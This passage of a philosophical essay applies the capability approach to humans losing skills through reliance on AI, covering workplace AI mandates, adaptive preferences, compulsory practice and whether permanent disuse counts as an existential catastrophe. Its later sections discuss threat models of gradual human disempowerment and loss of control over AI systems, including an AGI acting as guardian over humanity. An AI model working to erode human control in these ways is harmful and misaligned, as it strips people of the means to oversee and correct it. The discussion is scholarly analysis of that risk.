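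They interpret this as jobs becoming narrower and more specialised. If so, workers will have fewer chances to practise a wide range of abilities, and beginners fewer chances to acquire them. But the combined score measures the total level of ability that jobs require, so it could fall even if a job still called for as many different abilities as before. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT, and one of the two measures, which counts research and news about AI, ranks physical stamina as the ability most exposed to it. Above all, the database records what jobs require, and an accountant whose job no longer calls for mental arithmetic may still be very good at it.

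To find out whether abilities are failing to pass to the next generation, researchers would need to test young people without help and also count the competent teachers left in each field.

### Why children have to do things, not just be able to

Most writers on capabilities who would let adults leave their opportunities unused make an exception for children. Schweiger and Graf argue that children are entitled, as a matter of justice, to actual functionings, such as being healthy and educated, and that this entitlement gradually shifts to capabilities as they grow up. They point out that a child who had been free to leave school at seven would later have good reason to blame her parents and the state.

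Nussbaum defends compulsory education and health care by arguing that "functioning in childhood is necessary for capability in adulthood". A woman who can write an argument and chooses not to still has the capability, but a girl who never writes one won't acquire it. Schweiger and Graf argue that functionings also matter for a good childhood. Young children can't yet make all their own decisions, and a toddler gains nothing from a long list of options.

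The economists Jérôme Ballet, Mario Biggeri and Flavio Comim have developed the idea of "evolving capabilities", in which what a child does at one age helps to determine what she can do at the next. Sen's formula for the capability set leaves out this link between practice and ability, which is strongest in childhood, when most abilities are still forming.

Even if the country's adults have lost nothing by letting machines write for them, its schools should not let pupils do the same. Schweiger and Graf ask only that each child reach a threshold in each important functioning, so a child need not learn everything her grandparents knew. A ten-year-old doesn't need to diagnose illness, but she needs to read, reason and handle numbers well enough that studying medicine at eighteen will be a real option for her and not just a formal one.

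A school can make a pupil write an essay, but it is harder to make her practise planning her life, because if the school makes all her decisions, she never learns to make them herself. Rosalind Dixon and Nussbaum, whom Schweiger and Graf quote, want children to have as much freedom to decide as their actual or potential capacity for reasoned choice allows. In the country, this might mean letting a fourteen-year-old plan a journey or choose her subjects without an AI system, and live with a poor choice if it does no lasting harm.

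Ballet, Biggeri and Comim also stress that a child's capabilities depend closely on her parents'. A girl whose parents have never weighed a serious decision for themselves may have nobody at home to learn this from. Adults therefore have a reason to keep using their own abilities for their children's sake, whether or not anyone has the right to make them.

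## Deciding whether disuse was freely chosen and whether practice may be required

A man who eats nothing because his employer dismisses anyone who takes lunch is not fasting, even if his kitchen is full. Likewise, the people of the country that has relied on AI for decades freely stopped using their abilities only if they could really have gone on working and deciding for themselves. No law stopped them, but those who worked unaided may have lost their jobs, people may have stopped wanting what seemed out of reach, or their thousands of small choices may have added up to something nobody wanted.

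If people freely chose to stop using their abilities, respect for their choice is a reason to leave them alone. If they didn't, it is a reason to change something, though not necessarily to make them practise.

### What it costs to work unaided

Some employers already penalise people for doing the work themselves. According to *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, an internet company in Shenzhen wants AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and missing the target affects their quarterly ratings. DingTalk, which makes office software, forbids its staff to write documents or notes themselves. At some companies, people have passed off their own proposals as AI's work to get them approved. Anyone who relied on those companies' statistics would record disuse where people were still using their abilities in secret.

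Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, describes employers who require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process) or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. These reports show that a person can be legally free to work unaided and still face consequences for doing so, though they do not establish how common such rules are.

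Sen's capability set contains combinations of functionings, not single ones, so it suggests a test of whether disuse was freely chosen. A surveyor may be free to survey by hand and free to earn a living as a surveyor, but the judge has to ask whether she can do both at once. She can't if her employer would dismiss her for surveying by hand.

Competition can have the same effect without any rule. If she needs three days for a job that a colleague with AI finishes in one, she will probably lose her clients. Students can face a similar problem. In the Turkish experiment, students with an ordinary chatbot did better on practice work and worse on the exam than those with a textbook. If their teachers had graded the practice work, the textbook group would have got lower marks despite learning more.

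The surveyor's clients have not wronged her, since nobody owes her business, but the judge should still record that she could not support herself by unaided work. Her freedom to work unaided is a matter of degree, because almost every option has some drawback. She could still realistically choose to survey by hand if it cost her a tenth of her income, but if it cost her all of it, she would have that option only formally.

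To measure how much the prospect of lower pay or ratings deters staff from working unaided, an employer could offer a randomly chosen group a year of unaided work with no effect on either. If hardly anyone accepted, those penalties were not what had been stopping them. The trial would have to use people who still have the skill, because those who have lost it would refuse on any terms.

### Sour grapes

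In a fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting something because they can't have it. As Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this happened unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting the impossible. His definition concerns only how the preference forms, and doesn't require it to be bad for the person.

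Sen worries about people in poverty who learn to take pleasure in "small mercies" and so report more happiness than their circumstances warrant. Nussbaum applies the same concern to people who do not want the items on her list because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has distorted their preferences.

Adaptation can mislead a judge who counts only options. Robeyns points out that a person may have a capability but believe that she doesn't, or that it is not for someone like her. The judge will then wrongly treat her not using it as a choice to respect. A group with low aspirations may also leave important capabilities off its own list.

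Some evidence supports this. The social policy researcher Tania Burchardt studied a large group of British people born in 1970. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But Robeyns also quotes David Clark's conclusion, from development studies, that the evidence gives "only limited support" to claims about adaptation. Burchardt's method would also be hard to use in the country. She could compare children from poor and comfortable homes, but if everyone in the country has grown up with the same machines, there is no group raised without them to use as a comparison.

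The order of events would be more informative. The fox turns against the grapes after he fails to reach them. If people in the country left their planning committees while they were still good at the work and could easily have stayed, sour grapes cannot explain why they left. But if they began to call politics tedious only after they could no longer follow it, Elster's explanation becomes plausible. Old surveys and diaries might show which happened.

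### Treating people as dupes

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks outsiders are too quick to find adaptive preferences in other people. In *Adaptive Preferences*, she argues against defining these preferences as failures of autonomy, because this encourages experts to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She wants to define them by their effect on well-being instead. For her, an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arises in conditions bad for flourishing, and might change if the person examined it and experienced better conditions.

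In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader warns against three mistakes, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One is to treat a choice as a sincere preference when the person is making the best of a bad situation. Another is to overlook a trade-off that someone else has imposed. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. It would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't value her health. The third is to confuse an unfamiliar way of life with a deprived one.

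All three mistakes would be easy to make in the country. A programmer who lets AI write her code because her employer insists has not shown that she dislikes programming. A man who delegates his letters so that he can care for his father might not have to make that trade-off if he had more help. And a judge who has spent his life on committees may not see what is good about growing roses.

Khader's definition also fits the country badly. Its people are healthy, comfortable and at peace, so their conditions are hardly bad for basic flourishing, and being unable to read a map does not conflict with it. If any of their preferences are adaptive in her sense, the most likely one is the wish to have a machine plan their whole lives. But someone would still have to argue that planning one's life is part of basic flourishing, and not just part of a philosophical ideal of the good life.

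Begon shows how the judge can doubt people's preferences without insulting them. She distinguishes preferences that are irrational, or a poor guide to people's own interests, from preferences that are a poor guide to what society owes them. The people of the country may be right that they are happy as they are, but they could still have a claim to elections they can understand, just as a contented disabled man can still have a claim to a wheelchair.

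Khader's last condition suggests another test. Some of the country's people could spend six months on a planning committee, with training, real powers and compensation for their time, and then decide whether to continue. If nearly all of them chose to return to gardening, that would be good evidence that they prefer it. The training is essential because people who feel incompetent may leave for that reason alone.

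Six months on a committee could also distort a preference, because people get used to committees as well as to machines. Mill's answer in *Utilitarianism* was to trust those who have experienced both of the things they are comparing. That rule is reasonable here, though it favours neither side in advance. The country's people today have not experienced both ways of life, and neither had their ancestors who never had the machines.

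### A result that nobody chose

People can also make a series of free and sensible choices that lead to an outcome none of them wanted. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, each of whom needs medical advice four times a year. The last human medical practice needs 2,000 visits a year to stay open. On each visit, a patient is $5 better off with the machine, which is cheaper and quicker. But every patient would pay $50 a year to keep human doctors in the town.

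One patient's choice makes almost no difference to whether the practice survives, so everyone uses the machine every time and the practice closes. Compared with always seeing a doctor, each person saves $20 a year and loses something worth $50 to them. They could have kept the practice open by each seeing a doctor once every five years, at an average cost of $1 a year per person.

The same thing can happen within one life. A woman who uses satellite navigation on every journey may forget how to read a map so gradually that she never has an occasion to decide whether she minds.

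A government could find out whether people accept the combined result of their individual choices, as well as each choice, by describing the likely result in advance and letting them vote on whether to prevent it. If the town's residents understood what would happen and still rejected a levy of $1 a head, they would have chosen to lose their doctors. The country can no longer hold such a vote in advance, but it could ask people in other countries that have not yet delegated so much, or hold the vote now among citizens who have tried both ways of life.

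The obvious reply is that hardly any change in history would count as free if people had to choose it as a whole. People adopted most technologies without such a choice. Nobody voted to give up horses, candles or telegrams, and few people think their great-grandparents lacked freedom because they bought a car without considering what would happen to blacksmiths.

This reply succeeds for most of the country's losses. A judge shouldn't call people unfree merely because they drifted out of surveying or long division. But the history of the car is only partly reassuring, because in some cities cars left people without a safe way to walk to the shops. People in those cities could still change course, and they argued about traffic, voted, and sometimes closed streets to cars. A population that has handed over public judgement has lost this way of correcting its mistakes. If drifting into a technology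 is acceptable partly because people can reverse it later, this defence is weakest when the abilities they lose are the ones they would need to reverse such changes.

### Selling oneself into slavery

Even an informed and unforced choice can be troubling if it ends later choices. In *On Liberty*, Mill agrees that the law should void a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill usually leaves people's voluntary choices alone, partly because their choosing something is evidence that they find it desirable, or at least endurable. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, so his staying afterward is no evidence that the arrangement suits him. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that a man be "free not to be free".

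A doctor who stops practising to grow roses is not much like the slave, because she can take up something else if she tires of roses. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, distinguishes particular abilities, such as reading or riding a bicycle, from the second-order ability to choose among them and arrange them into a life. The doctor has lost a particular ability. Someone who has let a machine make all her plans for thirty years may have lost the second-order ability. If so, her continued use of the machine is as poor a guide to her interests as the slave's continued service.

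The woman's case still differs greatly from the slave's. Other people force a slave to stay, but nobody would make her return if she left her AI system. She also loses her ability gradually and may be able to regain it, whereas the slave loses his freedom all at once. Mill noticed that his reasoning applied far beyond slavery, and he allowed that the necessities of life continually require people to accept some limits on their freedom.

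Mill's argument also does not support making anybody practise, because the law only refuses to enforce the contract. It does not order the man to do anything with his liberty. By analogy, the country could refuse to enforce any agreement that put a person's affairs under an AI system for life, and could require companies to let users leave and take their records with them.

### Boxing without gloves

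Nussbaum writes that almost everyone who uses the capability approach would prohibit slavery, even if a majority favoured it and the slave had signed a contract. She is much less definite about other choices that seem to destroy capabilities, such as selling an organ, taking hard drugs or playing dangerous sports. She thinks reasonable people can disagree about these choices when adults make them, and that societies usually reach compromises, which don't always make sense. For example, alcohol is legal in most places although it is extremely destructive.

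She would generally allow reasonable safety rules and leave the details to politics, unless a rule takes away an option that people need to live with dignity. Her example of an option that a government might remove is boxing without gloves. A ban interferes with some people's choices, but boxers can still box.

By this standard, the country could probably require an AI system to ask its user what she wants before it rearranges her life, since she could still delegate as much as she liked afterwards. A ban on delegating would be more like a ban on boxing. Nussbaum's approach leaves the many cases between these two to the political process, which is sensible as long as citizens are able to take part.

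Some egalitarians would say that a person who knowingly let her abilities fade has no complaint. But the Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less, so people may lose an ability, or fail to acquire one, without any sense of taking a risk. The principle also requires a real alternative, which the programmers in Shenzhen may not have had. And it doesn't cover harm to people who made no such choice, such as a young woman who wants to study medicine and can find no human teacher.

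Even where the principle applies, it determines only who should bear the consequences. A judge can hold people responsible for losing an ability and still record that they have lost it. Similarly, a motorcyclist who breaks his leg by riding too fast still has a broken leg, and hospitals treat it.

### How a theory of options can end up requiring activity

Nussbaum and Sen reject Arneson's case for making people live healthily, but Nussbaum makes some exceptions. Claassen (2014) examined these closely in *Capability Paternalism* and concluded that a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functionings in several kinds of cases, so its supporters cannot assume that such cases will remain rare.

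The table groups some examples by the reason for requiring a functioning or limiting a choice. The grouping is new and is not Claassen's.

| Reason | Familiar example | What it might justify in the country |
|---|---|---|
| The person is too young to decide | Compulsory schooling | Pupils write their own essays |
| Merely offering the option would be degrading | Governments treat people with respect whether or not they ask for it | Offices that use AI still hear a citizen's complaint |
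| The choice would end later choice | A ban on voluntary slavery | Nobody can sign away her affairs for life |
| The activity is dangerous | Gloves in boxing | AI systems ask before taking an irreversible step |
| Other people's capabilities depend on it | Vaccination against measles | Some doctors stay in practice so that others can learn |
| The ability fades without use | Refresher courses for health workers | Adults practise the abilities that justice requires them to have |

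The last reason, which concerns training, could apply much more widely than the others. Most people accept that children have to read and write in order to become adults who can. Claassen argues that this reasoning does not stop at eighteen if abilities need exercise throughout life. The argument has four steps:

1. A just government makes sure that every adult has certain capabilities.
2. Having a capability includes having the skill, as well as the outside conditions for using it.
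3. People keep a skill only if they use it.
4. The government must therefore make sure that adults use these skills.

But using a skill is a functioning. If a theory meant to protect people's options, and to let people decide whether to take them up, required practice, it would be requiring people to be active.

Brune explains why a government cannot easily avoid this. He thinks a person's internal ability and her external opportunity would each need a separate minimum level. A government can supply polling stations, libraries and medical schools without asking anything of its citizens, but it can't give them the ability to weigh public questions unless they do some weighing. Brune himself thinks the concept of a capability makes it hard for Nussbaum to avoid paternalism by separating capabilities from functionings.

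The third step is an empirical claim that is true of some skills more than others, and hardly anyone has tested it for planning or political judgement. The argument also does not call for compulsion where people already get enough practice, as with loving their children or playing cards.

A more interesting objection to the fourth step is that a government may do its duty by offering free training and letting adults refuse, because it owes people the opportunity to keep their abilities. But a man who cannot read and lives next to a free evening school has the opportunity to become literate, and he still can't read the letter on his table. The school is enough only if justice requires that he be able to learn to read, rather than that he be able to read. On that weaker requirement, a population could lose every ability on Nussbaum's list without any injustice, as long as free training remained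 available.

Neither answer is comfortable for someone who values both choice and a guaranteed minimum. Offering training seems to be enough for skills like reading a map or diagnosing illness, since an adult who refuses can still change her mind. It is less clearly enough for practical reason, because deciding whether to accept the training uses the same ability that may have faded.

### What keeps the requirement small

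Claassen names three things that determine how far the requirement spreads. One is the threshold, the level of each capability that justice demands. Park and colleagues' model of practice and forgetting, though flawed, shows how much the threshold could matter. In the model, people who forget a tenth as fast as they learn must do a third of their tasks unaided to keep 80% of their ability, but only a sixth to keep 50%. A country that wanted its citizens to be able to spot an absurd budget would need to require far less practice than one that wanted them to be able to write the budget.

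A longer list of abilities would also require more practice. If each ability took two hours a month, people would spend twenty hours a month on compulsory exercises for a list of ten, but only four for a list of two. Nussbaum's ten capabilities would take less time than that list of ten, because several, such as health, need no practice. Claassen's narrower list gives a government fewer occasions to require anything.

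The requirement also depends on how the theory treats people who are responsible for their own loss. If someone who chose to let an ability fade has no further claim to it, the government has no duty to make her practise. This would shrink the requirement more than anything else, but the theory would no longer guarantee the minimum to everyone. It also would not apply to people who lost an ability without knowing they were losing it.

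### Comparing the remedies

A government that wants people to keep some abilities has several options. The table compares them by what happens to someone who refuses, which roughly measures how much each restricts liberty.

| Remedy | What happens to someone who refuses | Where it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to work unaided | Nothing | Any job in which employers penalise it | Slower workers still lose customers |
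| Tools that leave the user part of the work | She changes a setting | Writing, planning, diagnosis | Most people may change the setting |
| A paid reserve | Nothing, since only volunteers join | Diagnosis, surveying, navigation | Useless for abilities that everyone needs |
| Education | Pupils must attend, adults need not | Forming abilities in the first place | Adults may lose them later |
| Compulsory practice for certain professions | She may lose her licence | Medicine, aviation | Only helps while people want to join |
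| Compulsory practice for everyone | She pays a fine or worse | Taking part in government | Restricts liberty most |

Where people gave up their skills under pressure, a right to work unaided should come before any requirement to practice. It would be perverse to let an employer punish a programmer for writing her own code and then make her attend evening classes because she has forgotten how. According to the review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader similarly holds that when people choose sensibly under bad conditions, we should change the conditions and leave their preferences alone. Employers would have to accept slower work or show that working unaided endangered someone. A hospital, for example, could reasonably refuse to let a doctor ignore a machine that catches more cancers.

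Tools can preserve some practice, as the guided tutor in the Turkish experiment did. An AI doctor could prompt a human colleague for her diagnosis before showing its own, and a planning system could prompt its user to write down what she wants from the year before it makes suggestions. If people can turn these prompts off, they lose very little liberty. A law against turning them off would be a real burden, especially for a woman whose disability makes it hard to do the part that the tool leaves to her. The law might also achieve little, because a user who wants to move on can type any guess.

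A paid reserve also leaves people free, apart from the taxes it requires. Suppose the country pays 10,000 doctors to practice unaided for one day in a five-day week. This equals 2,000 full-time salaries. At $100,000 each, they would cost $200 million a year, or $4 for each of the country's 50 million people. If one day a week is enough to keep the doctors competent, this is a cheap way to protect the ability to diagnose.

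Compulsory practice is easiest to defend when people have taken on responsibility for others. A pilot's passengers have a strong interest in her ability to fly by hand, and she can choose another career if she doesn't want to practise it. The requirement restricts her only in her work as a pilot.

Jury service is a closer precedent than school for requiring practice from the whole population. Many countries make ordinary adults listen to evidence, argue with strangers and reach a decision that matters, usually for a few days at a time with long intervals in between. A country could likewise choose citizens by lot to decide some public questions, and let them use AI to find information but not to choose the verdict. People who accept jury service can hardly object to this in principle. Its purpose is to protect everyone's control over the government, whether or not deliberating is good for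 the people who have to do it. The state could give them some choice of subject and date.

Arneson could go further and favour practice because it makes people's own lives better. But his support for making people healthy does not commit him to this, because almost everyone benefits from health, while a contented gardener is much less certain to benefit from planning her life. Sen and Nussbaum would refuse to compel her for her own good, and compulsion would probably fail here anyway, because if a government ordered her to hand in a plan for next year, she could ask the machine what to write.

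## Deciding when the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe

If one country forgot how to train doctors, it could invite some from abroad. But an existential catastrophe has to happen to humanity as a whole, so suppose the entire world now lives like the country that has relied on AI for decades, with no outsiders to ask for help.

Whether this loss is an existential catastrophe depends on what such a catastrophe destroys. This raises Sen's question again of whether to look at what people could do or at what they actually do, although the philosophers who wrote the main definitions were not discussing Sen.

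### Destroyed potential and wasted potential

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sees this potential as the futures that remain open to us, so it resembles a capability set for the whole species. Losing it means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation beyond recovery, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

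By this definition, people who could resume running their own affairs tomorrow still have their potential, even if they haven't used it for a thousand years.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) also refers to potential in its definition of existential risk, which covers threats of the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". But two of his four classes of catastrophe depend on what humanity ends up achieving. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, where its productivity and control over nature would be close to the highest possible. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One variety of flawed realisation is very close to the world imagined here, because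 humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use.

Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation covers a humanity that "never" reaches technological maturity, a word that describes what happens rather than what could have happened. People who could reach maturity in any century but always preferred to garden would have stagnated permanently. Bostrom's classes are therefore closer to counting functionings than Ord's definition is. The difference is one of emphasis, though, because Bostrom's classes also refer to capabilities. "Irremediably" implies that nobody could put things right, and technological maturity is itself a matter of what humanity is able to do.

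Humanity's potential can go unrealised even when nothing has destroyed it, but the two are easy to confuse. *Existential catastrophe*, a glossary entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as an event that destroys humanity's potential, then correctly adds that this potential "can fail to be fully realized even if our species survives indefinitely". Almost any history would fall short of the best one possible, and most of them would not be catastrophes.

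Judging the loss also depends on whose lives count. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that by "humanity" he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to our species. If AI systems can have good lives, a world of idle humans and thriving machines might contain a great deal of value that a measure of human capabilities alone would leave out. That value would not undo the humans' own loss, so the rest of the argument concerns them.

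### Potential that nobody will ever use

Suppose that people keep every ability but will certainly never use any of them again. In one sense they still have potential. A sugar lump that never touches water is still soluble, and a judge who will certainly never take a bribe is still able to take one. But their lives will go exactly as they would if they had lost their abilities.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares three things that "potential" could mean. An example with invented numbers can show how they differ. In it, a future in which people take up their abilities again has a value of 100, a future of comfortable disuse has a value of 20, and immediate extinction has a value of 0. People who have stopped using their abilities have a 1% chance of ever starting again.

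Potential could mean the value of the best future still possible. It would then be 100, however unlikely people were to use their abilities. Greaves rejects this reading because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible (a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring back an extinct humanity). She also imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future still possible after the takeover would be nearly as good as before, yet the takeover looks like a clear case of existential catastrophe.

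Potential could instead be expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. That gives

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8

Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the fraction but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Permanent disuse of humanity's abilities might qualify, because the expected value would then be very low even though nobody had lost any.

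An intermediate reading uses the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action. On this reading, people who could start using their abilities again whenever they chose would score close to 100. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because people will not act well. For instance, if "humanity" includes a dictator, the best course is for him to resign, so his regime no longer looks so bad. This is a good objection to using the reading as a general definition, but it is weaker in a world without a dictator, where the reading distinguishes people who won't change course from people who can't.

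The certainty in this example also needs an explanation. Suppose people remain able and free to start again, and each generation has a 1% chance of doing so, whatever earlier generations did. With four generations to a century, the chance that nobody has started again after 1,000 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. After 10,000 years it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, 10,000 years is 1% of that time.

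The chances would not really be independent, since children learn from their parents what is worth doing. Still, it would be very strange for disuse to be certain to last forever among people who could stop it. A judge who somehow learned that it would last should suspect that something was preventing people from starting again, or that they had lost the ability to consider it. If he found neither, and each generation had considered the alternatives and still chosen not to use its abilities, it would be better to say that humanity had wasted its potential than that it had lost it. This distinction matters in practice because an argument may be enough to get people to use the potential they are wasting, but someone would have to restore potential they had lost, if anyone can.

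It would also be hard to say when the catastrophe happened. Greaves notes that one might not count humanity never settling space as an event, and the same is true of people never holding another serious election. An event that made such elections far less likely could still qualify as an existential catastrophe. So could a slow decline, under a version of her definition that compares humanity's prospects at two dates and doesn't require a dramatic moment in between.

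### Losing influence without losing skill

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a decline. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. People do most of the producing, and most of what they produce is for other people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

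AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less money to spend, and strikes and boycotts become less effective. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and AI may help it shape their opinions, which makes it harder for them to organise. Companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion in ways that make them wealthier still. Because people would be losing influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, it would be harder for them to use the state to protect their economic position, or culture to keep the state in check.

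Nearly all of this is loss of control. It involves skill when firms and workers expect a machine to take over some kind of work and so stop investing in the human ability to do it, sometimes before the machine is ready. People would mostly never develop the ability, as with students who avoid a subject because they expect no jobs in it.

The loss of control doesn't depend on that step. If trains drive themselves, a driver could keep her licence and pass every unaided test, but no passenger would notice if she went on strike.

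Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues consider even this an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chooses. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and this could end in human extinction.

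The most important claim here is that the loss would be "effectively irreversible". Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to expect that reversing it would be difficult, since people who tried to restore human influence would be competing with people who did not. But governments don't always neglect people whose work they don't need. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, and politicians everywhere court pensioners. These examples are only partly reassuring, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and both Norway and the pensioners still rely on a working population. No society has ever done without human labour, so nobody has observed whether people in such a society could regain their influence. Kulveit and colleagues also say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This is worrying, but it does not show that no plan could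 work, and a less competitive world might have more time to find one.

### A guardian for the whole human race

Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that stop serving human interests, whereas Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, assumes that AI will go on serving them. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (a system that can do a very wide range of human tasks) that is much cleverer than people. People let it choose their meals, jobs and partners because it chooses better than they do. He argues that it eventually becomes illogical for them to decide for themselves, because they would get worse results.

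Krook next expects people to lose their capacity for critical thinking, for making decisions and even for looking after one another. He treats the loss of control as a further development, in which institutions come to prefer the machine's faster and better decisions and resist human ones. He compares the outcome to conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who can't make decisions in her own interest. In this comparison, the loss of skill is the excuse for the loss of control, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* people could lose control while still fully competent.

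Conservatorship doesn't always work as the comparison suggests. The singer Britney Spears released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas while under one, so a person can lose control of her affairs and remain very good at her job. A court ended the arrangement in 2021, after thirteen years. If a court can restore someone's control, the loss is not irrevocable. Krook's worldwide guardianship would be harder to end because everyone would be under it, including any remaining judges, who might rely on the same AI to decide whether people were fit to look after themselves.

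Krook also holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He notes that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by saying that the slaves were happy, and he quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, on why the slaves' singing showed the opposite. Douglass's reply refutes the slave owners' evidence, but we can't infer from it what to think about people who really are content and whom nobody is holding captive. A nun who takes a vow of obedience gives up a good deal of autonomy, and few people would say that nothing in her life could make up for it.

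People may also be able to take a decision back even when doing so would be illogical. A chess player who only wants to win would be illogical to ignore a computer's advice, but he can still ignore it. Krook's argument establishes an existential catastrophe only if people lose the ability to refuse as well as a reason to refuse. Deskilling could remove that ability if it weakened the judgement people need to consider refusing, but no experiment has yet tested for that.

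### Four societies that look alike

The table describes four invented worlds. Activity is the share of work and public decisions that people handle themselves. Unaided performance is their average score without AI, as a percentage of their grandparents' score at the same age. The time to regain ability assumes full-time training for as many people as needed. Control is the chance that people would ever succeed in taking work and decisions back from AI if they tried.

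| Society | Activity | Unaided performance | Time to regain ability | Control over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2% | 100% | None | 99% |
| Rusty | 2% | 40% | 3 years | 99% |
| Untaught | 2% | 5% | 25 years | 95% |
| Locked out | 2% | 5% | 25 years, if anyone allowed it | 1% |

In the intact society, people could still do everything their grandparents did. In the rusty one, they learned the skills but have let them decay. People in the untaught society never learned them, but they still have books, teaching systems and a few competent old people. The locked-out society has the same resources, but a small group controls the AI systems and refuses to let anyone use them for teaching or take over the systems' work.

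Daily life would look the same in each of these worlds. Someone who counts only options, someone who counts only activity, and someone who counts both would judge them as follows.

| Society | Options only | Activity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | No loss | The same verdict on all four | A waste, but not a catastrophe |
| Rusty | A loss that people can repair in a few years | The same verdict on all four | A harm |
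| Untaught | A serious loss for people now alive | The same verdict on all four | A serious harm |
| Locked out | Probably a catastrophe | The same verdict on all four | Probably a catastrophe |

A judge who counts only activity has to treat the four societies alike, because people do 2% of the work in each. He will call all of them catastrophes if he thinks poorly of gardening and expects the 2% to last, and none of them if he thinks well of gardening. He would also miss the change from an untaught society to a locked-out one, because the group could seize the systems overnight and everyone would still be gardening the next morning. He could reasonably reply that he cares about future activity too, and that people without control are less likely to become active again. But he would then be studying what people are able to do, as evidence about what they will do.

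The other two judges disagree most about the intact society, where only the one who counts both capabilities and functionings regrets that people govern so little of their own lives. They differ less about the rusty society, because both accept that a doctor who needs three years of retraining can't treat a patient today and so lacks a capability. The judge who counts both adds that people were doing too little even before their skills faded. The doctor's loss would be minor if relearning took three months, but if it took thirty years, she would be little better off than someone in the untaught society.

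In the untaught society, a person's capabilities can differ greatly from humanity's potential. A sixty-year-old woman there who wants to be a doctor has permanently lost the chance. Once people decide to act, humanity has lost at most 25 years, which is 0.0025% of a million years. One can therefore consider her loss grave and unjust but not existential. The definitions don't imply that only existential losses matter.

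### The change that makes the difference

The locked-out society differs from the untaught one almost entirely in control, which falls from 95% to 1%. Suppose that people who are free to take their affairs back would try to do so sooner or later. With the values used above, 100 for a future in which they succeed and 20 for one of comfortable disuse, the untaught society's expected value is

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96

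For the locked-out society it is 20.8, as in the earlier example. That is a 78% fall, so the lockout is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

This result depends heavily on how good a comfortable life without self-government is. If it is worth 60 instead of 20, the fall is only 38%. With a threshold of 50%, the lockout counts as a catastrophe only if such a life is worth less than about 48. Ord's standard for an unrecoverable dystopia, "little or no value", is also demanding, and a healthy population that falls in love and plays cards doesn't obviously meet it. Someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes human history worthwhile will call the lockout a catastrophe, while someone who cares mainly about pleasure may not even see a large harm.

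But people who have lost control can't count on staying comfortable. Their comfort depends on the group that runs the machines, or on whoever inherits the machines, much as the potentate's subjects depended on his whim. If there is an even chance that their lives will eventually become worthless, a comfortable life worth 60 is worth only 30 on average, and expected value falls by 69%. This risk is the better reason for regarding the lockout as a probable catastrophe, because it should also persuade people who don't value self-government for its own sake.

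The 1% is the chance that people break free at any time in the future, as in Greaves's dictatorship. If they instead had a 1% chance in each generation, they would very probably be free within 10,000 years. That would be an appalling period of history, but it might leave most of humanity's potential intact.

Changing only the skills has less effect than one might expect. If the locked-out people had all of their grandparents' skills, they would still be locked out, like the train driver whose strike nobody notices. If the untaught society lost its books, teaching systems and last competent teachers but kept control of its AI, people would have to rediscover medicine and surveying without teachers, as their ancestors did, which might take thousands of years. In the meantime, the machines would go on treating the sick, and people could still tell them what kind of world they wanted.

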